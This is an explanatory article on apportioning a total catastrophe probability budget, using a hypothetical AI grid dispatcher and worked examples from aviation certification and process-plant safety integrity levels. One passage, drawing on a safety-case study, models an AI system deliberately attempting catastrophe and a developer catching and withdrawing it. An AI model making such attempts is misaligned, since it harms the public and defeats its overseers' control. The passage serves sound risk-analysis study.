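# Dividing a Total Catastrophe Budget Among Components, Failure Modes and Time

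## What does it mean to divide a catastrophe budget?

A catastrophe budget is the highest total probability of catastrophe that a regulator, operator or other responsible body accepts for a stated system over a stated period. Engineers can rarely design to this number directly, so they split it into shares, such as one for each part of the system or one for each year of operation. Each team then works to keep its part within its share. Reliability engineers call this splitting allocation or apportionment. The *Reliability Engineering Handbook, Volume 2* describes apportionment as assigning an allowable unreliability to each level below the whole so that the whole meets its goal.

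*Reliability Allocation*, a NASA note by Adams, starts from a requirement that the chance of safe crew return over the life of a spacecraft programme exceed 0.99. Because the vehicle is reusable, the requirement has to cover every flight as well as every system on board. If the programme has 100 flights, the accepted 0.01 chance of losing a crew comes to about 10⁻⁴ per flight. Ten critical systems with equal shares would then each be allowed 10⁻⁵ per flight.

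A manager who skips this step and wants a 95% chance that a machine survives its first year might make the common mistake of asking for 95% from each of its thirteen subsystems. If any one failure stops the machine and the failures are independent, the machine's chance is 0.95¹³, or about 51%, even though every subsystem meets its target. According to the textbook *Reliability and Six Sigma*, allocation is essential when different design teams or subcontractors build the parts, since each needs a figure in its own specification. Reliability Analytics' *Reliability Allocation* treats these figures as approximate guides to feasibility. If current technology cannot deliver one subsystem's share, the designers modify the system and reassign the shares until every share is achievable.

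### A power grid with a budget of one in a thousand

In a hypothetical example, an AI system dispatches a regional power grid for five years, which means it decides which power stations run, and at what output, so that supply matches demand at every moment. A catastrophe here is a region-wide blackout that lasts more than a week. The grid's operator sets a budget of 10⁻³, accepting at most a one-in-a-thousand chance that the system causes such a blackout over the whole five years. This number is also hypothetical, and nothing below depends on its being the right one.

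A budget's period and definition of harm matter as much as its number. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) collects several safety limits from other industries, which use different units. The UK nuclear regulator treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 10⁻⁴ per plant-year, while the US aviation limit for failures that would prevent safe flight and landing is 10⁻⁹ per flight-hour. Such figures must be converted to the same harm over the same period before they can be compared or added.

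There are four natural ways to cut the grid's 10⁻³.

- **Components.** The shares go to the demand-forecasting software, the optimiser that picks the schedule, the communication link to the power stations and the human control room.
- **Failure modes.** A failure mode, in the definition of *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), is a particular way a system might fail. One mode for the grid is a schedule that overloads lines until they trip one after another. Another is a set of instructions that damages large transformers, which the operator cannot replace within a week.
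- **Time.** An even split gives 2 × 10⁻⁴ to each year, though an operator could also give the first year more, or hold some back for the last.
- **Actors.** The AI developer, the grid operator and the telecoms company each answer for a share.

These four schemes each divide the same 10⁻³. If the optimiser, which the developer built, damages the transformers in the second year, that one event counts against a share in every scheme, so adding the optimiser's share to the transformer-damage share counts it twice. A share from one scheme can be divided further using another. For example, an optimiser with 3 × 10⁻⁴ for the five years has 6 × 10⁻⁵ a year if the split is even.

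*CENTRY* (2026), a framework for continually monitoring AI risk, defines the total allowable risk as B = B⁽ᴰ⁾ + B⁽ᴴ⁾ + B⁽ᴹ⁾, with one term each for datasets, hardware and models. A cause that belongs to none of the three, such as an operator misreading an alarm, gets no share of the budget. Adams's illustrative model also leaves out some causes for simplicity, including weather, human error and common-cause failures (single causes that disable several parts at once), and he lists them in his note as additions for an expanded model.

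The usual remedy is to reserve part of the budget for causes that nobody listed. The grid's operator might give 2 × 10⁻⁴ to forecasting, 3 × 10⁻⁴ to the optimiser, 1 × 10⁻⁴ to the communication link and 2 × 10⁻⁴ to the control room, leaving 2 × 10⁻⁴ in reserve. If the optimiser's team can only support a figure of 4 × 10⁻⁴, that is visibly 10⁻⁴ over its share, and somebody has to give up that much of the budget or change the design.

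### How the probabilities combine

Adding the shares is legitimate because of the union bound: the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances. For example, a blackout might have two possible causes, with chances of 10% and 20%. If they can never occur together, the chance of a blackout is exactly 30%. If they are independent, it is 28%, because the sum counts twice the 2% of cases in which both occur. If the rarer cause only occurs alongside the more common one, it is 20%. The chance never exceeds the sum, so the shares can be added without knowing how the causes are related.

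The bound is often only slightly more cautious than a calculation that assumes independence. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) applies it to a caregiver robot that runs on a language model and has three safety layers, with illustrative success rates of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92. The failure chances add to 0.23, so all three layers hold with probability at least 0.77, whatever the dependence between them, compared with 0.787 if they were independent. For two independent causes at 10⁻⁴ each, the sum is too high by only 10⁻⁸. The bound becomes useless when the probabilities are large, and the sum can even exceed 1, according to PTC's *Cut Set Summation*, the documentation of a program for analysing fault trees. A fault tree is a diagram that traces one unwanted event down to the combinations of smaller failures that would cause it.

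Rates add as well. *MIL-HDBK-338B*, a US military reliability handbook, gives an example with five subsystems in series, so that the failure of any one stops the whole. Their failure rates are 0.010, 0.005, 0.040, 0.020 and 0.0025 per hour, which add up to 0.0775, or one failure about every 12.9 hours. The total alone does not show that one subsystem accounts for just over half of this rate. Even if the other four never failed, the time between failures would not quite double.

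Some catastrophes need several things to go wrong together. A bad schedule blacks out the region only if the backup controller also fails to stop it. If a bad schedule and a backup failure each have probability 10⁻³ and are independent, the probability of both is 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶. Without assuming independence, we can conclude from the two numbers only that the joint probability is at most 10⁻³. Multiplying probabilities, unlike adding them, is therefore not safe by default, and engineers have disagreed over real cases. *Conservative bounds for the pfd* describes one in which the claimants multiplied 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻² for two protection channels to reach a required 10⁻⁶, and it doubts the reasoning.

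The chance of catastrophe accumulates over time as exposures repeat. If a system faces n independent exposures, each with probability p of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 1% risk, this is 9.6% after ten exposures, close to the union bound of 10%, and 63% after a hundred. Where exposure is continuous, analysts use a hazard rate, the chance of catastrophe per unit of time given that none has happened yet. If the rate is small and constant, the chance over a period is close to the rate times the length of the period.

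That is how a very small rate becomes a noticeable probability:

| Exposure at 10⁻⁹ per hour | Total hours | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| One hour | 1 | 10⁻⁹ |
| One year, continuous | 8,760 | 8.8 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Five years, continuous | 43,800 | 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 1,000 independent copies, five years each | 43.8 million | about 4% |

The last row matters for software, which costs almost nothing to copy. A limit that looks very strict for one installation leaves a 1-in-25 chance of catastrophe somewhere among a thousand, though copies that share a flaw may fail together, which changes the figure. In the other direction, the grid's budget of 10⁻³ over five years allows an average hazard rate of about 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. A single cause at 10⁻⁹ per hour uses about 4% of that budget, so it has room for 22 such causes but not 23.

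The formula for repeated exposure also assumes that people carry on as before after a near miss, but they may not. *Safety Cases* (2024), which analyses how developers could justify deploying advanced AI, considers an AI system that might deliberately attempt something catastrophic, and a developer that withdraws all its AI systems as soon as it observes one clear attempt. Catastrophe then happens only if an attempt succeeds before the developer catches one. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the developer catches every failed attempt, the total risk can't exceed 1%, however many attempts the system would otherwise have made. Without the withdrawal, a hundred independent attempts would bring the risk to 63%. A time budget for such a system therefore has to state what the operator will do after a warning.

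### The chance of harm and the chance that the bound is wrong

A claim such as "below 10⁻³ with 99% confidence" contains two probabilities, and people often confuse them. The harm probability is the chance that the catastrophe happens. The bound-failure probability is the chance that a stated upper limit on the harm probability is false.

*Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) gives an example that separates a limit on failures from the doubt about whether a system meets it. A protection system must act when something goes wrong, and engineers call each such occasion a demand. If testers put the system through 4,602 demands and see no failure, they can claim with 99% confidence that it fails on fewer than one demand in a thousand. The 10⁻³ is a limit on how often the system fails. The remaining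 1% is the chance that the true figure is worse than 10⁻³, perhaps far worse. More testing without failure would shrink the 1% without changing the system. A safer design would lower the failure probability, but the testers would still need evidence to be confident in it. The 99% also assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the testers notice every failure.

A catastrophe budget has to cover both the claimed failure probability and the doubt about that claim. Suppose an assessor knows only that the failure probability is below y, with doubt x. In the worst case, the system is certain to fail if the bound is false, and Bishop and colleagues show that the assessor must then allow for a failure probability of up to x + y − xy. With y = 10⁻³ and x = 0.01 this is about 0.011, eleven times the claimed bound. To plan for only 10⁻³, the assessor would need 99.91% confidence in the stronger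 bound of 10⁻⁴. Bishop and colleagues regard this result as too conservative to be useful in practice on its own, but failure-free operation lowers the figure quickly. An assessor who starts with 99% confidence in a bound of 0.0005 must at first plan for 0.0105, and after 50 demands without failure the figure is 0.00057.

When a budget is divided, the chances of error in each component's bound can also add up. If ten teams each show with 99% confidence that their component is within its share, the chance that at least one of them is wrong may be as high as 10%, by the same union bound that justified adding the shares.

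The symbol δ adds to the confusion because papers use it for different quantities. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose that a public authority set an acceptable failure probability δ for an AI system before anyone measures the system against it. In *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026), δ is the confidence parameter, set at 0.05, and the limit on the failure probability is τ = 10⁻⁹. Supporting that limit by sampling alone would take about 3/τ, or three billion, runs without a failure. A reader who applied the second paper's δ = 0.05 to the first would conclude that the authority accepts a system that fails one time in twenty.

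The argument behind a bound can be faulty as well as the data. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, write X for the catastrophe and A for the soundness of the argument, and split the probability accordingly:

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

A report that calculates a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe gives only P(X | A), the probability if its argument is sound. If the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious flaw, and the catastrophe has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening given the flaw, the total is just over one in a million. That is about a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed. A flawed argument may err in either direction, but Ord and colleagues point out that when the calculated figure is extremely low, practically any other value is higher. The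 effect fades for moderate probabilities. This is a problem for apportionment, because dividing a budget more finely makes each share smaller and more easily swamped by the chance of a mistake in the analysis.

For AI, the bounds are already weak. Koessler and colleagues define a risk threshold as a limit on estimated risk, and they judge current estimates of AI risk highly unreliable. An AI system's estimated risk could therefore be below the threshold while its actual risk exceeds its catastrophe budget.

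### Guaranteed safe AI

One family of proposals would replace loose estimates with a calculated guarantee. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defines this family by three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects the world outside it. The safety specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a proof certificate, or a comparable quantitative assurance such as a bound on a probability, that the AI system meets the specification with respect to the world model. For the grid, the world model would cover power stations, lines, weather and demand; the specification would limit the chance of a week-long regional blackout over five years to 10⁻³; and the verifier would check the dispatch system against both. The paper names power grids among the infrastructure that such methods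 could help secure. It also suggests deploying a system for a finite period, after which the system shuts down or moves to a safe mode unless it passes verification again.

The guarantee depends on the world model being accurate. In a simple case given by Dalrymple and colleagues, the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, so a policy proven safe in the model over n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. A grid system that issues instructions every five minutes takes 525,600 steps in five years. By this bound, keeping the risk over those five years within 10⁻³ would require ε to be below about 2 × 10⁻⁹ per step. This is stricter than necessary, since most errors in a model of the grid would not black out a region for a week, but relaxing it would mean showing which errors are harmless.

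## How did aviation get from one accident target to a limit for each failure?

Aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour comes from a calculation British regulators made for Concorde in the 1960s. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a US Federal Aviation Administration circular on how manufacturers can show that an airliner's systems are safe, describes the steps. At the time, a severe accident happened about once per million flight hours, or 10⁻⁶ per hour. The British authority roughly estimated that 10% of these accidents came from the design of the aircraft's systems, and it wanted new designs to do no worse. That left 10⁻⁷ per hour for all systems together. The authority then assumed that an aircraft has at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each one an equal share, 10⁻⁹ per hour.

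A failure condition is a state that affects the whole aircraft, such as the loss of all pitch control, and it may have many causes. It counts as catastrophic if it would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. The limit applies to the condition rather than to any one part, so if twenty different combinations of faults can each cause the loss of all pitch control, their combined probability must stay within 10⁻⁹.

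According to the FAA, the British authority considered it onerous and somewhat impractical to list the real conditions and add up their probabilities. *System Design and Analysis*, an older text from the Joint Aviation Authorities (JAA), then the joint body of Europe's regulators, gives a reason that has more to do with timing. Nobody can tell whether an aircraft meets 10⁻⁷ until engineers have analysed every system numerically and combined the results, but the team designing the brakes needs a target long before then. The JAA concedes that the figure of 100 is arbitrary.

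By the union bound, 100 conditions at 10⁻⁹ each add up to at most 10⁻⁷, so the division keeps the total within budget as long as the guess of 100 conditions is not too low. An aircraft with 300 such conditions could meet every limit and still have a total probability of 3 × 10⁻⁷. Dividing the power grid's budget of 10⁻³ by 100 in the same way would allow each cause of a blackout 10⁻⁵ over the five years, and the total could exceed the budget if there were more than 100 causes.

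### What the 10⁻⁹ does and does not promise

The FAA adopted the British approach in 1982 and has kept the values since. Its regulation requires that *each* catastrophic failure condition be "extremely improbable", which the circular defines as a probability on the order of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour or less. A manufacturer has to show that each condition meets this limit, but the rule sets no numerical limit on their sum. The total of 10⁻⁷ appears only in the circular's historical appendix.

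The FAA also allows some leeway in these shares because data on component failures are seldom precise. It accepts a result within a factor of three of 10⁻⁹ as "on the order of" 10⁻⁹.

A condition is "extremely improbable" if nobody expects it to occur in the entire life of all aircraft of the type. Suppose a manufacturer sells 1,000 aircraft and each flies 60,000 hours, for a total of 60 million hours. A condition with a probability of exactly 10⁻⁹ per hour would occur 0.06 times on average, which fits the description. A hundred such conditions would together cause about six catastrophes.

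The FAA states that these values are neither accident-rate goals nor expectations, and that it has kept them because airliners have been acceptably safe in service. That safety comes from the numbers together with design principles such as backup systems, physical separation and warnings to the crew. A calculated probability of 10⁻⁹ does not satisfy the rule if experience indicates that the failure condition can happen. The 10⁻⁹ limit is a design check derived from a total accident target, and meeting it does not prove that the industry achieved that target.

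### From a function to a number

Manufacturers usually follow two documents from the standards body SAE International. ARP4754 covers the development of an aircraft and its systems, and ARP4761 covers the safety assessment. SAE revised ARP4761 in 2023 as ARP4761A. The FAA accepts these methods when manufacturers apply them correctly, and it advises using the latest version. The safety assessment has three main stages.

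It starts with a **functional hazard assessment**, early in the design. Engineers go through what the aircraft has to do, such as slowing down on the runway, and ask what would happen if each function stopped or misbehaved. They then put each failure condition into a class, and the class fixes the number:

| Class | Typical effect | Limit per flight hour, on the order of | Assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
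| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 10⁻³ | D |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ | C |
| Hazardous | Large loss of margins, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | 10⁻⁷ | B |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ | A |

In the **preliminary system safety assessment**, engineers use a fault tree to divide these numbers among lower-level failures. Suppose an automatic trim system causes a catastrophe only if its control channel runs away while the monitor that should stop it is dead. One way to meet 10⁻⁹ is to allow the channel 10⁻⁶ runaways per hour and the monitor a 1 in 1,000 chance of being dead at any time. The monitor's limit determines how often mechanics have to test it, which is every 500 hours if it fails at 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. Engineers use a separate common mode analysis to check that the two failures are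 independent.

When the design is complete, the **system safety assessment** repeats the calculation with the real components. If the channel runs away at 4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, the monitor can be dead no more than 1/4,000 of the time, so the test interval falls to 125 hours. An assessment of the whole aircraft then combines the separate system assessments, since several minor or major conditions can be hazardous or catastrophic together.

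The letters in the last column apply to errors in requirements, design and implementation, above all in software. Engineers can estimate how fast a valve will wear out from other valves, but a software error is present from the first day, and the JAA considers it infeasible to assess the number or kind of such errors that remain after testing. Manufacturers instead develop the software with a rigour that depends on the worst condition it could contribute to. The current software standard, DO-178C, sets 71 objectives for planning, reviewing and testing at level A and 26 at level D.

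This procedure does not turn level A into a probability. The FAA offers its numbers only for "statistically controllable" contributors to a hazard, so a fault tree result of 10⁻⁹ covers random failures and normally leaves out the chance that the software is wrong. Assurance levels can still be divided in a sense, because ARP4754 allows a manufacturer to develop two functions to level B instead of one to level A if the two are sufficiently independent and a catastrophe would require both to fail.

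### Hidden failures and a total that is not enough

In 1991, a Lauda Air Boeing 767 took off with undetected contamination in a valve that controlled a thrust reverser, the device that redirects an engine's thrust to slow the aircraft after landing. The contaminated valve and a short circuit together caused the reverser to deploy in flight, and 223 people died. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2022), a proposed rule change, uses this accident to argue that limits on average risk are not enough. Average risk is the risk on a typical flight of a typical aircraft. Specific risk is the risk on one flight given the condition of that aircraft, such as an undetected failure.

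The rules the FAA adopted in 2024 set two further limits for catastrophes that need only two failures, at least one of which could stay hidden for more than one flight. The probability that the hidden failure is present must not exceed 1 in 1,000. If it is present, the risk of catastrophe must not exceed about 10⁻⁵ per flight hour.

A worked example in the FAA circular shows how these limits interact with the total. One catastrophic condition has seven possible causes, each a combination of two or three failures, and the average flight lasts 2.5 hours. Failures marked A are active, meaning they are apparent at once, and those marked L are hidden.

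| Combination | Active failures, per hour | Hidden failures, chance of being present | Chance per flight | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A1: 10⁻⁷ | L1: 4 × 10⁻³ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁹ | Breaks the 1-in-1,000 limit |
| 2 | A2: 2 × 10⁻⁵ | L3: 10⁻⁵ | 5.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ | Breaks the 10⁻⁵ limit |
| 3 | A4: 10⁻⁵ | L3: 10⁻⁵ | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | Breaks the 10⁻⁵ limit, together with 2 |
| 4 | A4: 10⁻⁵ | L5: 10⁻⁵ | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | Passes |
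| 5 | A2: 2 × 10⁻⁵; A5: 10⁻⁶ | None | 1.25 × 10⁻¹⁰ | Extra limits do not apply |
| 6 | A3: 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ | L4: 10⁻⁶ | 1.6 × 10⁻¹² | Passes |
| 7 | A2: 2 × 10⁻⁵ | L1: 4 × 10⁻³; L2: 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ | Extra limits do not apply |

The seven chances add up to about 2.2 × 10⁻⁹ per flight. Dividing by 2.5 hours gives 8.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, which is less than the 10⁻⁹ allowed. Three of the combinations still break a limit.

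In the first, mechanics check for L1 only every 1,000 hours, so the chance that it is present can reach 4 in 1,000. The combination is rare because A1 is rare, but up to 4 in every 1,000 aircraft could be flying with only one of their two protections working. Checking every 250 hours would lower that maximum to 1 in 1,000.

Combinations 2 and 3 have the opposite problem. L3 is very unlikely, but on an aircraft that has it, either A2 or A4 would cause a catastrophe, and together they occur at 3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. The passengers on that aircraft face about a 1 in 13,000 chance of a catastrophe on a single flight. Checking for L3 more often does not lower the figure used for this limit, which is calculated as if L3 has already happened. The designers need more reliable parts in place of A2 and A4, a third layer of protection, or a way to detect L3 on every flight. A4 alone would be exactly at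 the limit of 10⁻⁵ per hour, but it fails because it shares L3 with A2 and their rates are added together.

The two local limits cannot replace the total either. A design exactly at both limits would have a risk of 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁸ per hour, ten times the 10⁻⁹ total. The FAA reports that the industry working groups chose 1 in 1,000 because existing safety analyses very rarely exceeded it, and 10⁻⁵ because typical components achieve it. A stricter figure could have forced the redesign of systems with an acceptable record. The limits codify what good designs already do and were not derived from the total. This makes them easier to meet, but it is no particular reason to think they are the right numbers.

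The FAA originally proposed to apply the first limit, 1 in 1,000, by law, where practical, to every hidden failure that could contribute to a hazardous or catastrophic condition. The avionics manufacturer Garmin objected that the limit would apply even when three or four other failures would also have to occur before a disaster. In the final rule, *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the FAA agreed to move the wider requirement into guidance and kept the legal limit only for two-failure combinations.

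For the grid, the backup controller is the obvious place to look for a hidden failure, because it does nothing on an ordinary day and could be broken for months before a bad schedule reveals it. An operator who looked only at the five-year total could miss that the region had spent a whole winter one mistake away from a blackout.

### No single failure, however unlikely

The rule also requires designers to assume, whatever the probability, that any single component or connection fails during any flight, and the result must not be catastrophic. If a part's failure would be catastrophic and had a probability of 10⁻¹² per hour, it would take up only a thousandth of one condition's share under a pure budget, but the design would still violate the FAA rule.

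There is a narrow exception for failures that any knowledgeable and experienced person would unequivocally agree cannot happen. The FAA forbids using probabilities to argue for this exception, and the JAA adds that a clean service record, however extensive, can never be enough to justify it. The reasoning resembles Ord and colleagues' point that a possible flaw in the analysis can outweigh a very low calculated risk.

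The FAA defines a single failure as any set of failures that the manufacturer cannot show to be independent. If one leak could disable two hydraulic pumps, the loss of both counts as a single failure. The manufacturer must therefore show that two failures are independent before multiplying their probabilities.

The FAA wrote the requirement into its general rule for aircraft systems in 1965 and dropped it by accident in 1970. It kept the requirement in its guidance and, from the 1970s, in separate rules for flight controls and engines. The general rule has included it again since September 2024.

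### The Boeing 737 MAX

Engineers choose a class for each failure in the functional hazard assessment, and every later step depends on that choice. Moving a failure by one class changes its limit by a factor of 100. The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can happen when the class is wrong.

Boeing gave the 737 MAX the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow. MCAS used only one sensor at a time. False readings set it off repeatedly on a flight in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019. The pilots lost control, and the two crashes killed 346 people.

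The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing had classed an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as a major failure condition. Major conditions are limited to 10⁻⁵ per hour and may result from a single failure, so a design with one sensor could comply. Had Boeing classed it as catastrophic, the limit would have been 10,000 times stricter, and the single-failure principle would have ruled out relying on one sensor, however reliable it was. At a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, 1,000 aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year would have about 30 such activations a year, which is acceptable only if crews deal with practically all of them.

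Boeing's engineers expected pilots to notice the nose moving, trim against it and, if necessary, switch off the electric trim. The Safety Board found that Boeing had tested this in a simulator by moving the tail without the other alerts that a failed sensor causes, so the test pilots faced a much simpler problem than the crews of the two aircraft did. Investigators for a committee of the US House of Representatives reported in 2020 that Boeing had assumed pilots would react within four seconds. In a 2012 simulator session, one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds and had described the outcome as catastrophic.

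The method's treatment of crew error made this mistake easier to make. The FAA does not consider it feasible to put a probability on crew error. If the warning is recognisable and the workload is not excessive, an assessor may assume that the crew takes the corrective action, and the calculation then leaves out any chance that they fail to. Otherwise, the assessor gives the crew no credit. For MCAS, the assumption that the crew would respond correctly was made one stage earlier, when the severity class was chosen, and it relaxed the target for the whole design.

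After the crashes, Boeing changed MCAS to compare two sensors. In a 2020 act on aircraft certification, Congress required safety assessments of significant design changes to consider realistic pilot response times. The 2024 circular accordingly says manufacturers should verify that crews will recognise a warning and can act on it in time, and should consider what happens if they respond late or not at all. This is an improvement because it tests the assumption about crew response, but it still does not produce a number for the crew. Aviation has no accepted way to check a share like the 2 × 10⁻⁴ that the operator in the grid example gave its control room.

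### Machine learning in aircraft

The established treatments for hardware and conventional software don't fit a component that learned its behaviour from data. It doesn't wear out like a valve, so there is no failure rate to look up. Assurance for conventional software relies heavily on tracing each requirement to the code that implements it, but no particular line of code in a neural network implements "recognise a runway".

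Regulators have so far mostly extended the second treatment. In the 2024 second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sets objectives for a model's data, training and verification, which it calls learning assurance. The paper covers models that stay fixed in service. ARP6983, a joint project of SAE and its European counterpart EUROCAE, is also a process standard.

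Unlike conventional software assurance, EASA also asks for a quantifiable bound on how much worse a model may do on new inputs than on the data used to develop it. Engineers could in principle put this bound into a fault tree, but it applies per input, while the failure limit applies per flight hour. A camera system that looks for the runway ten times a second makes 36,000 judgements an hour. If a single wrong one were catastrophic and the errors were independent, a limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour would mean fewer than 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ errors per image. Errors in successive images are not independent, since the same fog or glare affects all of them, so converting a per-image error rate to an hourly one requires a model of how errors cluster.

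## How do safety integrity levels divide a risk target among layers of protection?

Refineries, chemical plants and offshore platforms protect against each danger with several layers, and an accident happens only if all of them fail. The failure probabilities of the layers therefore multiply, whereas aviation's limits for separate failure conditions add. Most of this practice is based on IEC 61508, a standard for electronic and programmable safety systems that the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) first published in 1998 and last revised in 2010. A companion standard, IEC 61511, adapts it for companies that run process plants.

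To find the risk reduction factor, analysts estimate how often a dangerous event would happen without the protection and divide that by the frequency the owner or regulator tolerates. *Functional Safety*, a university course text (Lundteigen, 2026), gives the example of a tank whose pressure would exceed its design limit once in five years, where the tolerable frequency is once in 10,000 years. The protection must make the event 2,000 times rarer. One safety function, meaning a chain of equipment that detects a dangerous condition and acts on it, could do this alone if it failed on at most 1 demand in 2,000. A function that fails on 1 demand in 100 could also be enough if combined with a different kind of device that fails on 1 in 20.

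IEC 61508 sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs). The risk reduction figures below come from the 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024).

| Level | Failure probability per demand, for functions used less than once a year | Risk reduction factor | Dangerous failures per hour, for functions used more often or continuously |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10 to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
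| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The two sets of probabilities differ by a factor of 10,000 because a year has roughly 10,000 hours. A continuous function that fails 10⁻⁵ times per hour, the highest rate that SIL 1 allows, has about an 8% chance of failing within a year.

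The scale also limits how much risk reduction a designer can claim from one function. According to Lundteigen, engineers regard a failure probability below 10⁻⁵ as unrealistic and redesign the system instead. Some industries rule out SIL 4 for the same reason, but railway signalling relies on it because few other systems can reduce the same risk.

### A layer-of-protection analysis

The US Center for Chemical Process Safety developed layer-of-protection analysis (LOPA) to find out how much the existing layers reduce risk and how much further a new safety function must reduce it. Analysts take their list of causes from an earlier hazard study, in which specialists go through the plant section by section and consider what would happen if, say, the flow stopped or reversed.

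Suppose a vessel bursts if its pressure climbs unchecked, and the owner tolerates at most 5 × 10⁻⁷ bursts a year. A control valve sticks shut 0.1 times a year. The operator fails to respond to the alarm 1 time in 10, and the mechanical relief valve fails 1 time in 100. The vessel would then burst 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁴ times a year. To reach the target, a new safety function may fail on at most 5 × 10⁻³ of demands, or 1 in 200, which is in the SIL 2 range.

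The specification needs to state the required probability of failure on demand as well as SIL 2. A function that fails on nearly 1 demand in 100 still meets SIL 2, but it would leave almost 10⁻⁶ bursts a year, about twice the target.

Most accidents have more than one possible cause, and LOPA gives each cause its own row. The analysts multiply along the rows and then add the results. Here the operator could also cause the pressure rise by closing the wrong valve, say once in 20 years:

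| Cause | Times per year | Operator fails to stop it | Relief valve fails | Bursts per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control valve sticks | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Operator closes the wrong valve | 0.05 | 1 | 0.01 | 5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Total | | | | 6 × 10⁻⁴ |

The operator gets no credit in the second row, because someone who has just made a mistake is a poor safeguard against it. The new function can now fail on no more than about 8.3 × 10⁻⁴ of demands, which is SIL 3. Adding this row makes the requirement six times stricter. The calculation would leave out any cause that the hazard study missed.

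Lundteigen applies the same reasoning to the plant's ordinary control system. The system gets no credit if it caused the problem. Otherwise, its assumed failure probability can be no lower than 0.1, since it would be odd to trust equipment built for production more than the weakest equipment built for safety.

In Lundteigen's LOPA example, a tank would burst once in 833 years against a target of once in 10,000. A new function with a failure probability of 0.083 would just meet the target. The analysts choose 0.05, which reduces the frequency to once in 16,667 years and leaves a small margin that could serve as a reserve.

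The target for one event is a share of a larger target. According to Lundteigen, the offshore oil and gas industry often tolerates the loss of a main safety function, such as the control room or the escape routes, no more than once in 10,000 years. It typically holds each event that could cause such a loss to a limit ten times stricter. The factor of ten is a guess, like the factor of 100 that aviation uses to divide its own target.

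Multiplying several modest numbers soon produces an extremely small one. In an example table published by ABB, an equipment manufacturer, a distillation column ruptures 10⁻⁷ times a year without the safety function and 10⁻⁹ times a year, or once in a billion years, with it. This figure is valid only if the layers are independent, but a power cut or a badly trained maintenance crew can weaken several at once.

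### Sensor, logic and actuator

A safety function usually has three parts in series: a sensor that measures the pressure, a logic unit that decides whether to act, and an actuator such as a shut-off valve. If any part fails, the function fails, so their failure probabilities add. A common rule of thumb gives 35% of the function's allowance to the sensor, 15% to the logic unit and 50% to the actuator. The SIL 2 function above has an allowance of 5 × 10⁻³, so the shares are 1.75 × 10⁻³, 7.5 × 10⁻⁴ and 2.5 × 10⁻³.

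The actuator gets the largest share because valves spend years without moving and can stick. Suppose a valve develops a hidden, dangerous fault at a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour and mechanics test it at regular intervals. Its average failure probability is about half the fault rate times the interval, so a share of 2.5 × 10⁻³ allows 5,000 hours, or about seven months, between tests. An equal split among the three parts would shorten the interval to 3,300 hours. IEC 61508 uses this average for functions that act on demand, whereas the FAA's limit on hidden failures applies to the probability just before a test, which is twice the average.

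The percentages are starting points, but the sum must meet the requirement. Schneider Electric's product documentation gives the equivalent rule for continuous functions, which is to add the failure rates along the chain and check that the total is within the maximum for the level. If a sensor uses only a third of its share, the valve can therefore use more than its own.

A safety function made of three parts that each meet SIL 2 may not meet SIL 2 itself. If each part fails on 6 × 10⁻³ of demands, the total is 1.8 × 10⁻², which is only SIL 1. The draft third edition of the standard, presented in BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems. Part 1*, can apply to part of a safety function but does not give that part a final SIL of its own.

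### Faults without a failure rate

Until the 1980s, engineers built the logic of these systems from electromechanical relays. When programmable controllers arrived, many safety professionals objected that software faults could stay hidden for years until particular operating conditions triggered them. IEC 61508 classifies these faults as systematic failures, which have a definite cause, such as a programming error or a wrong specification, and recur until someone changes the design or procedure.

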